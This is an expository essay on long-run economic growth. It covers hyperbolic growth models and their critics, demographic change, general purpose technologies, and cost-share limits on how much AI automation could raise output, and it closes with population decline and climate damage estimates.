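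Kremer's 1993 model is simpler still. He mostly assumed that income per person stays at subsistence, so that population rises exactly as fast as technology allows. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, technology improves in proportion to the number of people, and so population growth is itself proportional to population. Roodman uses a more general form. If $y$ is the size of the population or the economy, its growth rate is

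$$g = s\,y^{B}$$

where $s$ is a constant and $B$ measures how strongly growth depends on size. When $B$ is zero, growth is steady and exponential. When $B$ is above zero, growth is hyperbolic.

The case of $B = 1$ shows why such a curve reaches infinity. An economy growing at 1% a year doubles in 50 years, rather than the 70 it would take at a constant rate, because growth speeds up along the way. By then it is growing at 2%, so the next doubling takes 25 years and the one after that 12.5. The endless series of doubling times adds up to only 100 years, so the curve reaches infinity within a century. In general, it does so after $1/(Bg)$ years, where $g$ is the current growth rate.

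In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates. They announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The world population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

### Roodman's test and the year 2047

Roodman wanted a model that allowed for luck, such as a plague or an early invention. In this theory, an event that changes the size of an economy also changes its growth for centuries afterwards. He therefore added a random shock at every instant, borrowing mathematics that economists use to price financial options. He then searched for the values of $s$, $B$ and two other parameters that made the recorded history most likely.

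Roodman's preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before. Kremer's estimates, based on population alone, ranged from 1.0 to 1.2. When Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from the same starting point, actual world product stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In a smaller set of 20 simulations, chance alone led one economy to take off by 3000 BCE, while others still had not done so by 5000 CE.

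When the model starts from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Other choices of data move the median to 2041 or 2060. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in $10^{69}$, but only if the equation is exactly right. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, partly because innovations take time to spread and production needs energy and natural resources. When he added resources that growth depletes to the model, output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could grow or shrink abruptly.

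The model fits some periods badly. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 came out at the 95th percentile of what it predicted. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after he added the earlier nineteenth-century data, which suggests that industrialization was a real break in the pattern rather than random variation. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been lower than the model predicts. If infinite output was 28 years away in 2019 and $B$ is 0.55, the formula for the infinite date implies that world product should have been growing at between 6 and 7% a year in 2019. Growth had averaged about 3.7% a year since 2000.

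Hanson's and Roodman's models both wrongly predicted that growth would keep rising after 2000. Comparing how well they fit earlier data also does little to show which is better. Hanson found that the best simple hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004, while his own curves had an average error of less than 2%. But each of his curves has eight adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. Roodman's statistical test rejects steady exponential growth over the whole of history, but that doesn't rule out Hanson's model, which has three growth regimes rather than one.

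### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The loop depends on more output leading to more people, which no longer happens. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the change to about 1880, when people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Rising output could still add to capital and technology, but in his account those two alone don't make growth accelerate. Growth instead settled at a steady pace, as a growing number of researchers made up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The rest of the world followed later, and the average number of children per woman fell from about five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s.

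This explains why the models overshoot, and it undercuts the date of 2047. That date assumes a loop that stopped working in the richest countries more than a century ago. For the date to hold, something else, such as machines that do people's work, would have to take the place of the missing births. Roodman allows that the recent steadiness may be a pause of a century or so before acceleration resumes. But one leading explanation for the fall in birth rates, which he reports from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. If so, acceleration caused its own end, and we have no reason to expect the old trend to return unaided.

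Some evidence doesn't fit Davidson's explanation well. World population growth kept rising until 1968, so the break fits the leading economies better than the world as a whole. And American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a steady rate. If people are the source of ideas, income growth should arguably have slowed too. The number of researchers grew much faster than the population, and Americans also use ideas from abroad, which may explain why it didn't. But the number of researchers can't outgrow the population indefinitely. Davidson therefore expects economic growth to slow as population growth does, if nothing else changes, and he considers stagnation this century highly plausible.

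### Guesswork in the early figures

Everything said so far about the years before 1500 depends on numbers that are partly invented. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates Kremer and Roodman both use, acknowledged this. "But we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky," they wrote. "Well, not often." Different authors' population figures rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they have largely copied and adjusted one another's work. In one widely used historical database, the estimated uncertainty is 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

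The data are weakest for the hunting era. Hanson used two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BCE, and Roodman found that one of them probably contains a mistake. The estimate was reported as half a million people, but it was based on 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, which gives about 9.7 million. That is more than double the usual figure for the population just before farming began, hundreds of thousands of years later. The corrected figure may be no more reliable than the original, but using it would leave no steady growth for Hanson's hunting term to describe.

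Income estimates also have problems. Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population where he had no figures before 1500. His series therefore has income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, across the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe because the survivors had more land each. He tested the effect of errors in the early figures by raising or lowering them all, the oldest by a factor of nearly three, and the date when his projection becomes infinite stayed between 2043 and 2050. But because this test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, it doesn't measure the effect of errors in opposite directions, such as a figure for 5000 BCE that is too high and one for 1000 BCE that is too low. Errors like that could create or hide an acceleration in the data.

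Hanson holds that growth during the farming era was roughly constant at about 0.08% a year for thousands of years, while Kremer and Roodman hold that it rose throughout. In Roodman's series, according to Davidson, growth first passed 0.03% in 5000 BCE and 0.3% in 1400, a tenfold rise before the steam engine. But the figures for those millennia are among the weakest, and some of the growth after 1400 was presumably a temporary spurt of recovery from the Black Death.

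In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel examined the early data, including archaeological datasets that he believes economists had not analysed before, and found very little support for hyperbolic growth. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The best-grounded datasets were weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. He also thinks that Kremer's model overstates innovation's role in premodern growth, and that it may no longer predict hyperbolic growth with newer data. In his view, a one-off change around the time of the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

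His criticism seriously weakens Kremer's version, but Garfinkel tested only the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy ($B = 1$). An economy whose growth rate rises more slowly than that, as in Roodman's estimate of 0.55, would still reach infinite size at a finite date. Garfinkel's main conclusion is that we know very little about growth before modern times, which also counts against Hanson's tidy regimes. A one-off change would still show that growth rates can jump, but not that they tend to.

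### When growth began to speed up in England

English records are much better than world estimates, because historians have wages and prices going back to the thirteenth century. The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson used them to estimate English productivity, allowing for the way plagues raised wages by killing workers. They found no productivity growth before about 1600, and growth from then on. This pattern looks more like a change of regime than a long acceleration. But England is only one country, and a world trend of a fraction of a per cent a year could be hard to tell from zero in a single economy.

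Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) offers a third reading, for productivity rather than output. He argues that total factor productivity grows by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. If it rises from 100 to 102 to 104, growth is about 2% at first but has dropped to 1% by the time productivity reaches 200. The yearly amount occasionally increases, and he finds such increases around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), also find that the additive pattern fits American data better than the exponential one. If they are right, the percentage growth rate of productivity falls over time unless the yearly amount increases again.

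According to the blog The Roots of Progress, Philippon suggests that the steps might be random, with a 0.5 to 1% chance of one each year. That would make at least one more step in the next century about 40 to 60% likely. But these odds are for changes much smaller than the start of farming, such as the step around 1930, which the blog links to the electrification of factories. The blog also argues that chance is an unsatisfying explanation, given how much growth has sped up over the long run.

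### Coal, institutions or useful knowledge

Historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. The three best-known explanations point to different warning signs, so forecasters don't know which ones to watch for.

Robert Allen's explanation is that English wages were high and English coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself in England before it did elsewhere. A forecaster who accepts this should track how much a machine costs compared with a worker for the same job, and look for a cheap new supply of whatever limits production. But coal added little to total output before the nineteenth century, so it can't explain growth that began around 1600.

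Douglass North and Barry Weingast gave more weight to institutions, especially the settlement that followed the revolution of 1688. Parliament gained control over the Crown's finances, which made it harder for kings to seize wealth or default on their debts, so people could invest with more confidence. On this view, changes in law and politics matter most, including changes in whether established firms can block newcomers. The English estimates also fit this view poorly, because they put the start of growth almost a century before 1688, though better institutions could still have helped growth continue.

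Joel Mokyr stresses useful knowledge. Natural philosophers, instrument makers and craftsmen increasingly shared what they knew, and more of them came to believe that knowledge could improve production. Relevant signs would be the number of researchers and how easily they can find and use one another's results. This explanation fits an early start best and also fits Hanson's count of journals. But it's harder to test, since knowledge has no standard unit or price, and historians dispute how much early science helped the people who built the first cotton mills.

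These explanations could all be partly true, and because there has been only one industrial revolution, nobody can vary one cause while holding the others fixed. Kremer's loop may explain why a breakthrough became more likely as the world's population grew, but not why it happened in England rather than in China, which had many times more people.

### The odds of another change

Davidson makes an argument that doesn't depend on any of these models being right. Growth has sped up greatly over history, and nobody has a well-tested account of why. Without one, he thinks, it would be strange to rule out another increase, and 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to do so. He gives recent data more weight for the next few years, and the longer history more weight for forecasts further ahead. The argument is modest, and by the same reasoning, someone who can't explain past growth can't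 rule out a long decline either.

Any estimate from history of the chance of another change in the pace of growth depends on whether we count years or doublings of the economy. Two changes in 10,000 years make about 2% per century. But Hanson suggested that the chance of discovering a new way to grow may depend on the size of the economy, in which case it makes more sense to count doublings. On his figures, world product had doubled about 26 times since the earliest humans, and the pace of growth had changed twice, or once every 13 doublings. At the recent pace of 19 years per doubling, the next century would contain about five, which puts the chance of another change at about one in three. Two events are too few to show which count is right, and a forecaster could defend any figure between 2% and one in three.

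Whatever the probability of another acceleration, we can't identify its cause from the output series, because the figures would look much the same whether a crop, a fuel or a machine had raised them. Roodman and Hanson both consider machine intelligence the most plausible cause, but neither inferred this from his curve. Hanson reached that view by asking which innovation could affect enough of the economy at once.

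## How much one technology can change: breadth of use and share of spending

Economists can judge how much of the economy an innovation could affect by its breadth or by its cost share. Breadth is how many industries use the technology and whether it helps people in them to invent. Cost share is the part of all spending in the economy that goes to the work the technology would take over. These measures can differ greatly. Nearly every American firm uses computers, but only about 3% of business income goes to pay for them.

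### General purpose technologies

In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general purpose technology, with the steam engine and the electric motor among their examples. They gave it three characteristics: firms in most sectors adopt it, it keeps getting better and cheaper for them, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, call these pervasiveness, improvement and innovation spawning.

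Most technologies have all of these marks to some degree, as Jovanovic and Rousseau admit, so the label depends on how strongly a technology shows them. They compared electricity with information technology (IT) in the United States, dating the arrival of each to the year it reached a 1% share in the median industry. Electricity, measured by horsepower, arrived in 1894, and IT, measured by capital stock, arrived in 1971.

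Electricity spread faster and more evenly than IT. Its use in factories levelled off by about 1929, after 35 years, and every branch of manufacturing took it up at about the same time. Computers and software made up more than 5% of the capital in the leading tenth of industries by 1975, while some other industries hardly used them until after 1985. But the price of IT fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity, and patents and trademarks rose much more strongly in the IT era than in the electricity era.

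Electricity was used more broadly than IT, but IT improved faster, and there is no agreed way to weigh one criterion against another. The most important criterion for growth may be how much a technology helps inventors, because their inventions can raise productivity in places where the original technology is never used.

### Perez's eras

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies innovation, analyzes long industrial eras rather than single technologies. In 1988 she and Christopher Freeman argued that each era has a key input whose relative cost is low and falling fast, whose supply seems almost unlimited for a long time, and which firms can use in many products and processes. In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, Perez (2009) writes more cautiously that the new industries of an era tend to include a cheap input that everyone uses, often a fuel or a material, together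 with new infrastructure such as railways. She counts five eras and dates each from one striking event. The last column below lists the key inputs that she and Freeman proposed.

| Era | Opening event | Where it began | Key input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford, 1771 | Britain | Cotton and iron |
| Steam and railways | Test of the *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 | Britain | Coal |
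| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant, 1875 | United States and Germany | Steel |
| Oil, cars and mass production | First Model T Ford, 1908 | United States | Oil |
| Information and telecommunications | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | United States | Microchips |

The conditions help explain why an invention can exist for years before it matters much. Bessemer steel was available in the 1860s and immediately improved trains and ships. But according to Perez's *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), it could become the key input of the next era only after further inventions, such as the open-hearth process, made it cheap.

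In the same essay Perez argues that AI belongs to the era that began in 1971 rather than opening a new one, because AI systems depend on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors. She describes AI as perhaps that era's third leap, after the microprocessor and the internet. She compares it to plastics, which reached nearly every industry in the middle of the mass-production era, and to electricity, which depended on cheap steel for its equipment and cables. She also thinks AI could prepare the way for a sixth era, perhaps in combination with biotechnology and new materials.

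Perez's point about dependence is correct, but it doesn't tell us how large AI's effects will be. Electricity depended on steel, and Jovanovic and Rousseau still rank it as one of the two most important general purpose technologies so far. Perez describes the computer era as one of mechanising mental work instead of manual work. A machine that could do most mental work would then complete that era, and its effect on the economy would be the same whichever era we put it in.

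Perez's eras are also different from growth regimes. She counts five since 1771, while Hanson counts only one change in the pace of growth over the same period. She says she is explaining how clusters of technologies spread and change society, and that growth is only one of the effects. Most of her eras left no clear mark on the long-run growth rate, so AI could open a sixth without leaving one either.

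### How AI scores on breadth

Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis used online job advertisements to look for general purpose technologies before their effects had appeared. If firms in many industries advertise for people with a certain skill, and some of those jobs are in research, the technology is probably spreading and helping people to invent. They compared a set of emerging technologies and found that machine learning, together with related data science methods, was relatively likely to be a general purpose technology. The advertisements date from before ChatGPT, so the excitement that followed its release did not affect the result. But an advertisement shows that a firm wants to try a technology, and many such trials fail.

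A better-known study, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, looks at tasks, using the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 counted a task as "exposed" if access to a language model would at least halve the time a worker needs for it without any loss of quality. The study estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. Around 15% of all tasks were exposed with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56% with further software built on top of the model.

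AI does very well on breadth. The gap between 15% and about half depends on software that other people still had to write, as we would expect of a technology that needs complementary inventions. The figures are guesses about time saved, made partly by one of the models under study, and they don't show whether firms use the models or how much more they produce when they do. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so the same exercise today would probably find more exposed tasks.

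### Steady growth through electricity and computers

We can't tell from how widely a technology is used whether it will change the growth rate. Jones's chart of income per person shows that American growth kept returning to about 2% a year as electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones arrived. Growth swung widely around that rate, but none of the swings lasted. Output per hour grew quickly around 1870, more slowly as electricity arrived in the 1890s, and faster again after 1915.

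One explanation, from Hanson, is that no single technology matters much to an economy with so many parts. Another, from Jones, is that these inventions kept growth from slowing down. If ideas get harder to find, an economy may need something as useful as electricity every few decades just to keep growing at 2%. On that view electricity was very important, because growth would have been lower without it, even though it brought no regime change. AI could be the next such technology and keep growth at 2% for a while longer, which Jones calls pessimistic but possible. He also thinks automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors had.

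Jovanovic and Rousseau drew a more hopeful lesson from the same history. They expected IT to follow electricity's path, with slow growth at first and fast growth later, and forecast that American growth would be higher in the first half of this century than in the 1950s and 1960s. Jones's chart shows no such rise so far, though the forecast period has more than 20 years left.

### Why the gains arrive late

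They based their forecast on the delay, well known to economic historians, between a technology's introduction and its effect on productivity. Thomas Edison's central power station in New York opened in 1882, and the Niagara Falls hydroelectric plant started up in 1894, but measured productivity began to rise only after 1915. Many early textile factories had replaced the steam engine with one electric motor and kept the shafts that carried power to every loom. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and power grids covered most towns. Microprocessors followed a similar course. Intel announced its first one in 1971, but in 2005 Jovanovic and Rousseau wrote that computers were only then showing up in the productivity figures.

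Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered an explanation they called the productivity J-curve. To get much out of a general purpose technology, a firm has to retrain its staff, redesign jobs and rebuild its procedures. This work is investment, but statisticians mostly don't count its results as output.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. It buys new software, and for a year ten of the workers reorganise the business while the other 90 produce 90 units. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, although the firm has produced a better way of working. The next year all 100 go back to their jobs and produce 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22% from the year before, but the real improvement on the starting point is 10%. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

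Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected the American figures for uncounted investment connected with computers and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% above the official level. That is a large correction to the level, but if it built up over 50 years, it would add only about 0.3 of a percentage point to annual growth, so counting the missing investment would not reveal a fundamentally different rate of growth.

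The J-curve means that weak productivity figures in the early years are poor evidence against a new technology. But advocates of any disappointing technology can also use it as an excuse, by saying that the gains are still to come. A forecaster who relies on it should be able to point to firms that are spending money and staff time on reorganisation. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the IMF's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) expects AI to need new ways of working, as steam and electricity did, but to raise productivity sooner than earlier general purpose technologies, if IT is a guide.

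### Hanson's process of elimination

A technology may be used in every industry but add very little to each. Hanson therefore looked at how much people spend on different parts of the economy. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each account for only a small percentage of economic activity in rich countries, so an improvement in just one of them could not cause the next jump in growth.

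Enthusiasts for fusion and solar power often propose energy as the next great driver of change. Suppose a country spends 5% of its income on energy and a new kind of reactor makes all of it free. If people use no more energy than before, the workers and equipment that supplied it can do other work, and the country's output rises by about 5%. That is a large benefit, equal to two or three years of ordinary growth, but it comes only once. People would use more energy if it were free, so the true gain would be somewhat larger.

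Hanson dismissed nanotechnology in the same way. Its most radical form would use machines to assemble products atom by atom. He thought this would only dramatically lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of American GDP. This view is narrow, since such machines might also make better computers or medicines. But someone who expects more from nanotechnology has to say which other industries it would affect.

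Labour is the exception, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Hanson added that much of the remaining third is an indirect cost of labour. Company profits, for example, largely reflect the past efforts of entrepreneurs. Any innovation that could replace human labour or greatly improve it would therefore affect most of the economy at once.

The two-thirds figure is sound, but his treatment of the rest is more doubtful. Part of it is rent on land and minerals, which work did not create. The remainder is earned by machines and offices that people did build, but that work is already done. A new technology can only make replacement machines and offices cheaper, and that takes time.

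### From a small improvement to an infinite one

Hanson's reasoning has a formal basis in a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In an efficient, competitive economy, the effect of a small productivity gain in one industry is

$$\text{percentage rise in GDP} \approx \frac{\text{industry's sales}}{\text{GDP}} \times \text{percentage rise in its productivity}$$

If carmakers become 1% more productive, they can build the same cars with 1% less of everything they buy. In a competitive economy their costs roughly equal their sales, so the saving is worth 1% of their sales, and other firms can use what the carmakers no longer need. If car sales equal 3% of GDP, the gain to GDP is 0.03%.

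The theorem holds only for small changes. Suppose software has a share of 2% and becomes a million times as productive. If the share stayed at 2%, GDP would rise by about 32%. But the share would probably fall, because people would spend less of their income on software as it became almost free. Each further improvement would then raise GDP by less.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how far this goes. They divide all the tasks in the economy into a group that machines come to perform with infinite productivity and a group that stays as it is. Call the output of these groups $Y_1$ and $Y_0$. With an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ between tasks, total output $Y$ satisfies

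$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = a_0\,Y_0^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + a_1\,Y_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are constants that reflect how important each group is. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so as $Y_1$ goes to infinity, its term shrinks to zero. The new level of output is then

$$Y_{\text{new}} = a_0^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}\,Y_0$$

Nobody can observe $a_0$ directly. But in a competitive economy the unchanged tasks' share of spending before the improvement, $1-s$, equals $a_0\,(Y_0/Y)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$. Substituting this removes both $a_0$ and $Y_0$ and leaves

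$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The most a technology could add depends only on the cost share $s$ of the tasks it takes over and the elasticity $\sigma$. The same formula gives the restaurant's ceiling of 200 meals when $s$ is one half and $\sigma$ is 0.5.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | Cost share | Output when σ = 0.5 | Output when σ = 0.3 |
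|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.02 times | 1.01 times |
| Manufacturing | 10% | 1.11 times | 1.05 times |
| Cognitive labour | 33% | 1.50 times | 1.19 times |
| All labour | 67% | 3.0 times | 1.60 times |

The shares for software and cognitive labour come from Jones and Tonetti. (For cognitive labour at σ = 0.3 they print a gain of 18%, apparently by rounding down.) The gains in the other two rows come from applying their formula to the shares Hanson used.

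Both shares from Jones and Tonetti are rough. The 2% share for software covers only the industry that publishes it, which excludes programmers who write software inside banks and car companies. The one-third share for cognitive labour comes from assuming that half of all wages pay for mental work that someone could do remotely on a computer.

Infinite productivity in the automated tasks would also add surprisingly little to a modest improvement. Suppose machines doubled productivity in the tasks that now make up cognitive labour, which is roughly the improvement Eloundou and colleagues required to call a task exposed. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, output would rise by 14%, most of the 19% that infinite productivity would bring. Beyond that, the remaining tasks limit output, so extending automation to more tasks raises output far more than perfecting it in the tasks machines already do.

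### How long the gain could last

Every figure in the table is a one-time gain. If machines took 20 years to take over all cognitive labour, and $\sigma$ was 0.3, growth would be about 0.9 percentage points higher in those years and then return to its old rate. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, growth would roughly double from 2% to 4% a year, again for 20 years. Even the tripling of output in the bottom row could support explosive growth of 30% a year for only about four years.

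A small cost share can therefore rule out a candidate whose effects stay within the tasks we have counted. To show that a candidate with a large share would bring a regime change, an advocate still needs a reason why productivity or the supply of workers would keep growing faster afterwards. The formula doesn't include any process that would cause this, because it holds everything else in the economy fixed.

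### What the formula leaves out

The results depend heavily on $\sigma$. At 0.75, infinite productivity in cognitive labour would multiply output by 3.4 instead of 1.2 or 1.5, and at 1 there would be no limit. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3. They cite a survey of many studies that supports an average of 0.3 between capital and labour, and newer estimates that range from 0.4 to 0.7. They regard these as upper limits on $\sigma$ between tasks, because businesses can also replace workers with machines by automating more tasks.

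They also point to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. When something becomes much more abundant and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, it is probably a poor substitute for everything else. This is good evidence, but it isn't uniform, because computers were also getting cheaper very quickly in the late 1990s and their share rose from 3.7% to 4.3%. Presumably firms were finding new uses for computers, which the formula doesn't account for, faster than the old uses were getting cheaper.

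The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so when machines take over mental work, the accountants and lawyers who used to do it produce nothing. In reality, many would find other jobs. If all of them did, and were as productive as the people already doing those jobs, the labour in the remaining tasks would double. Output would then rise by 100% rather than the table's 50% with $\sigma$ at 0.5, and by 48% rather than 19% with $\sigma$ at 0.3. The true figure probably lies between, since a lawyer can't quickly become an electrician. The gains with re-employment are much larger, but they too would happen only once.

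The gain from automation depends heavily on whether it covers most tasks or all of them. With 95% of tasks automated to infinite productivity, the formula gives a gain of 20 times when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 3.6 times when it is 0.3. With all tasks automated, the gain has no limit. Jones and Tonetti use this difference to explain why growth speeds up so slowly in their simulations.

### Cotton and steam in 1760

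Farming would easily have passed Hanson's test. Before people farmed, getting food must have taken up much of their working time, so a better way of producing it affected most of what they did. But a forecaster who applied the test in 1760, at the start of the industrial revolution, would have ruled out both cotton and steam. Britain's cotton industry was tiny, and the few steam engines in use mostly pumped water out of mines. By the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's estimates, cotton still made up less than 3% of British industrial output in 1770, and industry was much less than half of the economy. With cotton at perhaps 1% of the economy, infinite productivity in cotton would have raised British output by about 1%.

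That forecaster would have been right about steam for about 70 years. Crafts found that steam contributed very little to British growth before 1830 and made its largest contribution after 1850, some 80 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. By then steam engines powered factories, railways and ships. The share of spending that mattered was the share that went to all power and transport, including horses, water wheels and human muscle. In 1760 that was far larger than the share spent on steam engines.

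The formula's limit did not hold for cotton, for a different reason. Cotton's share of industrial output rose from under 3% to more than a fifth by 1831 while its price was falling, because buyers readily chose it over wool and linen. When one product can easily replace another, $\sigma$ is above 1 and the limit does not apply. The limit does apply to cloth as a whole, since even free cloth can't replace food or housing, but cotton had a lot of room to grow before reaching it.

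Cotton and steam may also have mattered only as parts of a larger group of changes, and a test of one machine at a time would miss their combined effect.

These cases suggest two corrections. Forecasters should count spending on all the work a technology could take over, and ask whether it could create large new uses. The first matters as much for machine intelligence as it did for steam, because a test based on the sales of AI companies, or on software's 2% share, would rule it out. The second makes Hanson's case against energy and nanotechnology less certain. Energy has a small share of today's spending, but nobody can be sure what people would do with ten times as much energy. Still, advocates of cheap energy would have to name new uses that could be worth as much as a large part of the present economy, because making existing work cheaper to power would not be enough.

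### When a small input runs short

Cost shares are a much worse guide to losses than to gains, as David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 when they extended Hulten's theorem to large changes. When an input that is hard to replace grows scarce, its price and its share of spending rise, and each further cut does more harm than the one before. The same input becomes less important as it grows more plentiful.

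Under the formula behind the table, if an input has a 2% share and $\sigma$ is 0.3, a tenfold increase in its supply raises total output by less than 1%, while a cut to one-tenth lowers total output by about half.

Oil is the standard example. Before the price shocks of the 1970s it was only a small share of world spending, so Hulten's theorem would predict mild damage from a modest cut in supply. Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the damage roughly tripled when they allowed for the difficulty of replacing oil. The harm is probably greatest in the first months, when drivers still have the same cars and factories the same boilers, and it shrinks as people find substitutes. So over a few years, a severe shortage of energy could matter far more than an abundance of it, although both start from the same small share of spending.

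## Other candidates: population, climate, biology, war and political order

Cost shares are a good test for drivers that make some kind of work cheaper, and by that test energy and nanotechnology look too small to cause a regime change. Other drivers change how many people are alive, how able they are, how much damage the weather does, or whether rulers let people trade and invent. We can compare these by asking how each would act, how large its effect is in published estimates, when it would come, how likely it is, and whether it would change the growth rate or only the level of output.

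### A shrinking population

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest edition, projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Women now have 2.3 children on average, one fewer than in 1990, and in more than half of all countries the average is below the 2.1 needed to keep a population constant. The decline could start much sooner. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, gives a possible peak of 8.9 billion by 2053.

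A smaller workforce produces less in total, but that alone doesn't make each person poorer. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, explains how income per person could suffer too. His model rests on an equation for ideas:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\,N^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of knowledge, $A$. It rises with the number of people, $N$, as in Kremer's loop, and falls as knowledge accumulates, because people find the easy ideas first. The constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength of these two effects, and $\alpha$ sets the overall pace. A growing population can make up for the harder search, but when population shrinks, both effects slow knowledge growth toward zero. People keep the ideas they already have, so income per person levels off while the population shrinks. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet.

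Suppose productivity is growing at 1% a year and population starts to fall by 1% a year, roughly what 1.5 or 1.6 children per woman would eventually produce. With Jones's estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find, income per person levels off 60 to 90% above its starting point. His formula puts growth at 0.3 to 0.4% a year after 50 years and at 0.1 to 0.2% after a century. In an older version of the theory, in which ideas don't get harder to find, income ends up 2.7 times as high. (Jones writes that knowledge would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling, but those figures match a population decline of 0.5% a year. At 1%, his formula gives about 50 to 75 years.)

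This would be a downward regime change, and it might become hard to reverse. In Jones's model, a government can raise the birth rate through policies such as subsidies, and if it does so early enough, population and income both grow forever. If it waits until productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet, because an extra person then adds too little to the stock of knowledge.

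Not everyone finds this alarming. In slides discussing the paper, Kortum (2022) imagined the last million people on earth and wasn't sure he cared if they were "only 2.7 times richer than us". Jones says his results are not a forecast. He lists three ways to avoid this outcome: AI could produce the ideas, medicine could reduce death rates to zero, or groups with high birth rates could become a larger share of humanity.

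Birth rates are falling for reasons that have little to do with AI, but the fall makes AI more valuable. When workers are scarce, wages rise, so replacing a worker with a machine saves more money. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries whose workforces are ageing faster install more industrial robots. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* (2026), the demographer Frank Swiaczny expects automation and AI to make up for part of the coming labour shortage.

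### Climate damage

Estimates of what warming will cost by 2100 differ by a factor of more than ten. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) is near the low end, with a loss of 3.1% of world output if the planet warms by 3°C over pre-industrial temperatures and 7.0% at 4.5°C. About half of the 3.1% comes from a survey of earlier studies. Barrage and Nordhaus add one percentage point for tipping points and, on their own judgment, half a point for everything the studies leave out.

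Near the high end, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) puts the loss at 53% of output per person for the same 3°C, with a 95% range of 29 to 77%. Most earlier studies compare a country's output in its hotter and cooler years. This method misses anything that affects all countries at once, so Bilal and Känzig looked at how world output changed after the whole planet was unexpectedly warm. They found that a 1°C shock would lower output per person by 14% six years later. In their data, global temperature also predicts droughts, storms and extreme rain much better than local temperature does. These and other extremes explain about half of the effect.

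These losses are relative to a growing economy. If income per person would otherwise grow at 2% a year, it would be 4.5 times today's level by 2100. A loss of 3.1% leaves it at 4.4 times, a difference that few people would notice. A loss of 53% leaves it at 2.1 times, as if growth had been 1% a year. A loss of 77% would leave people in 2100 hardly richer than people today.

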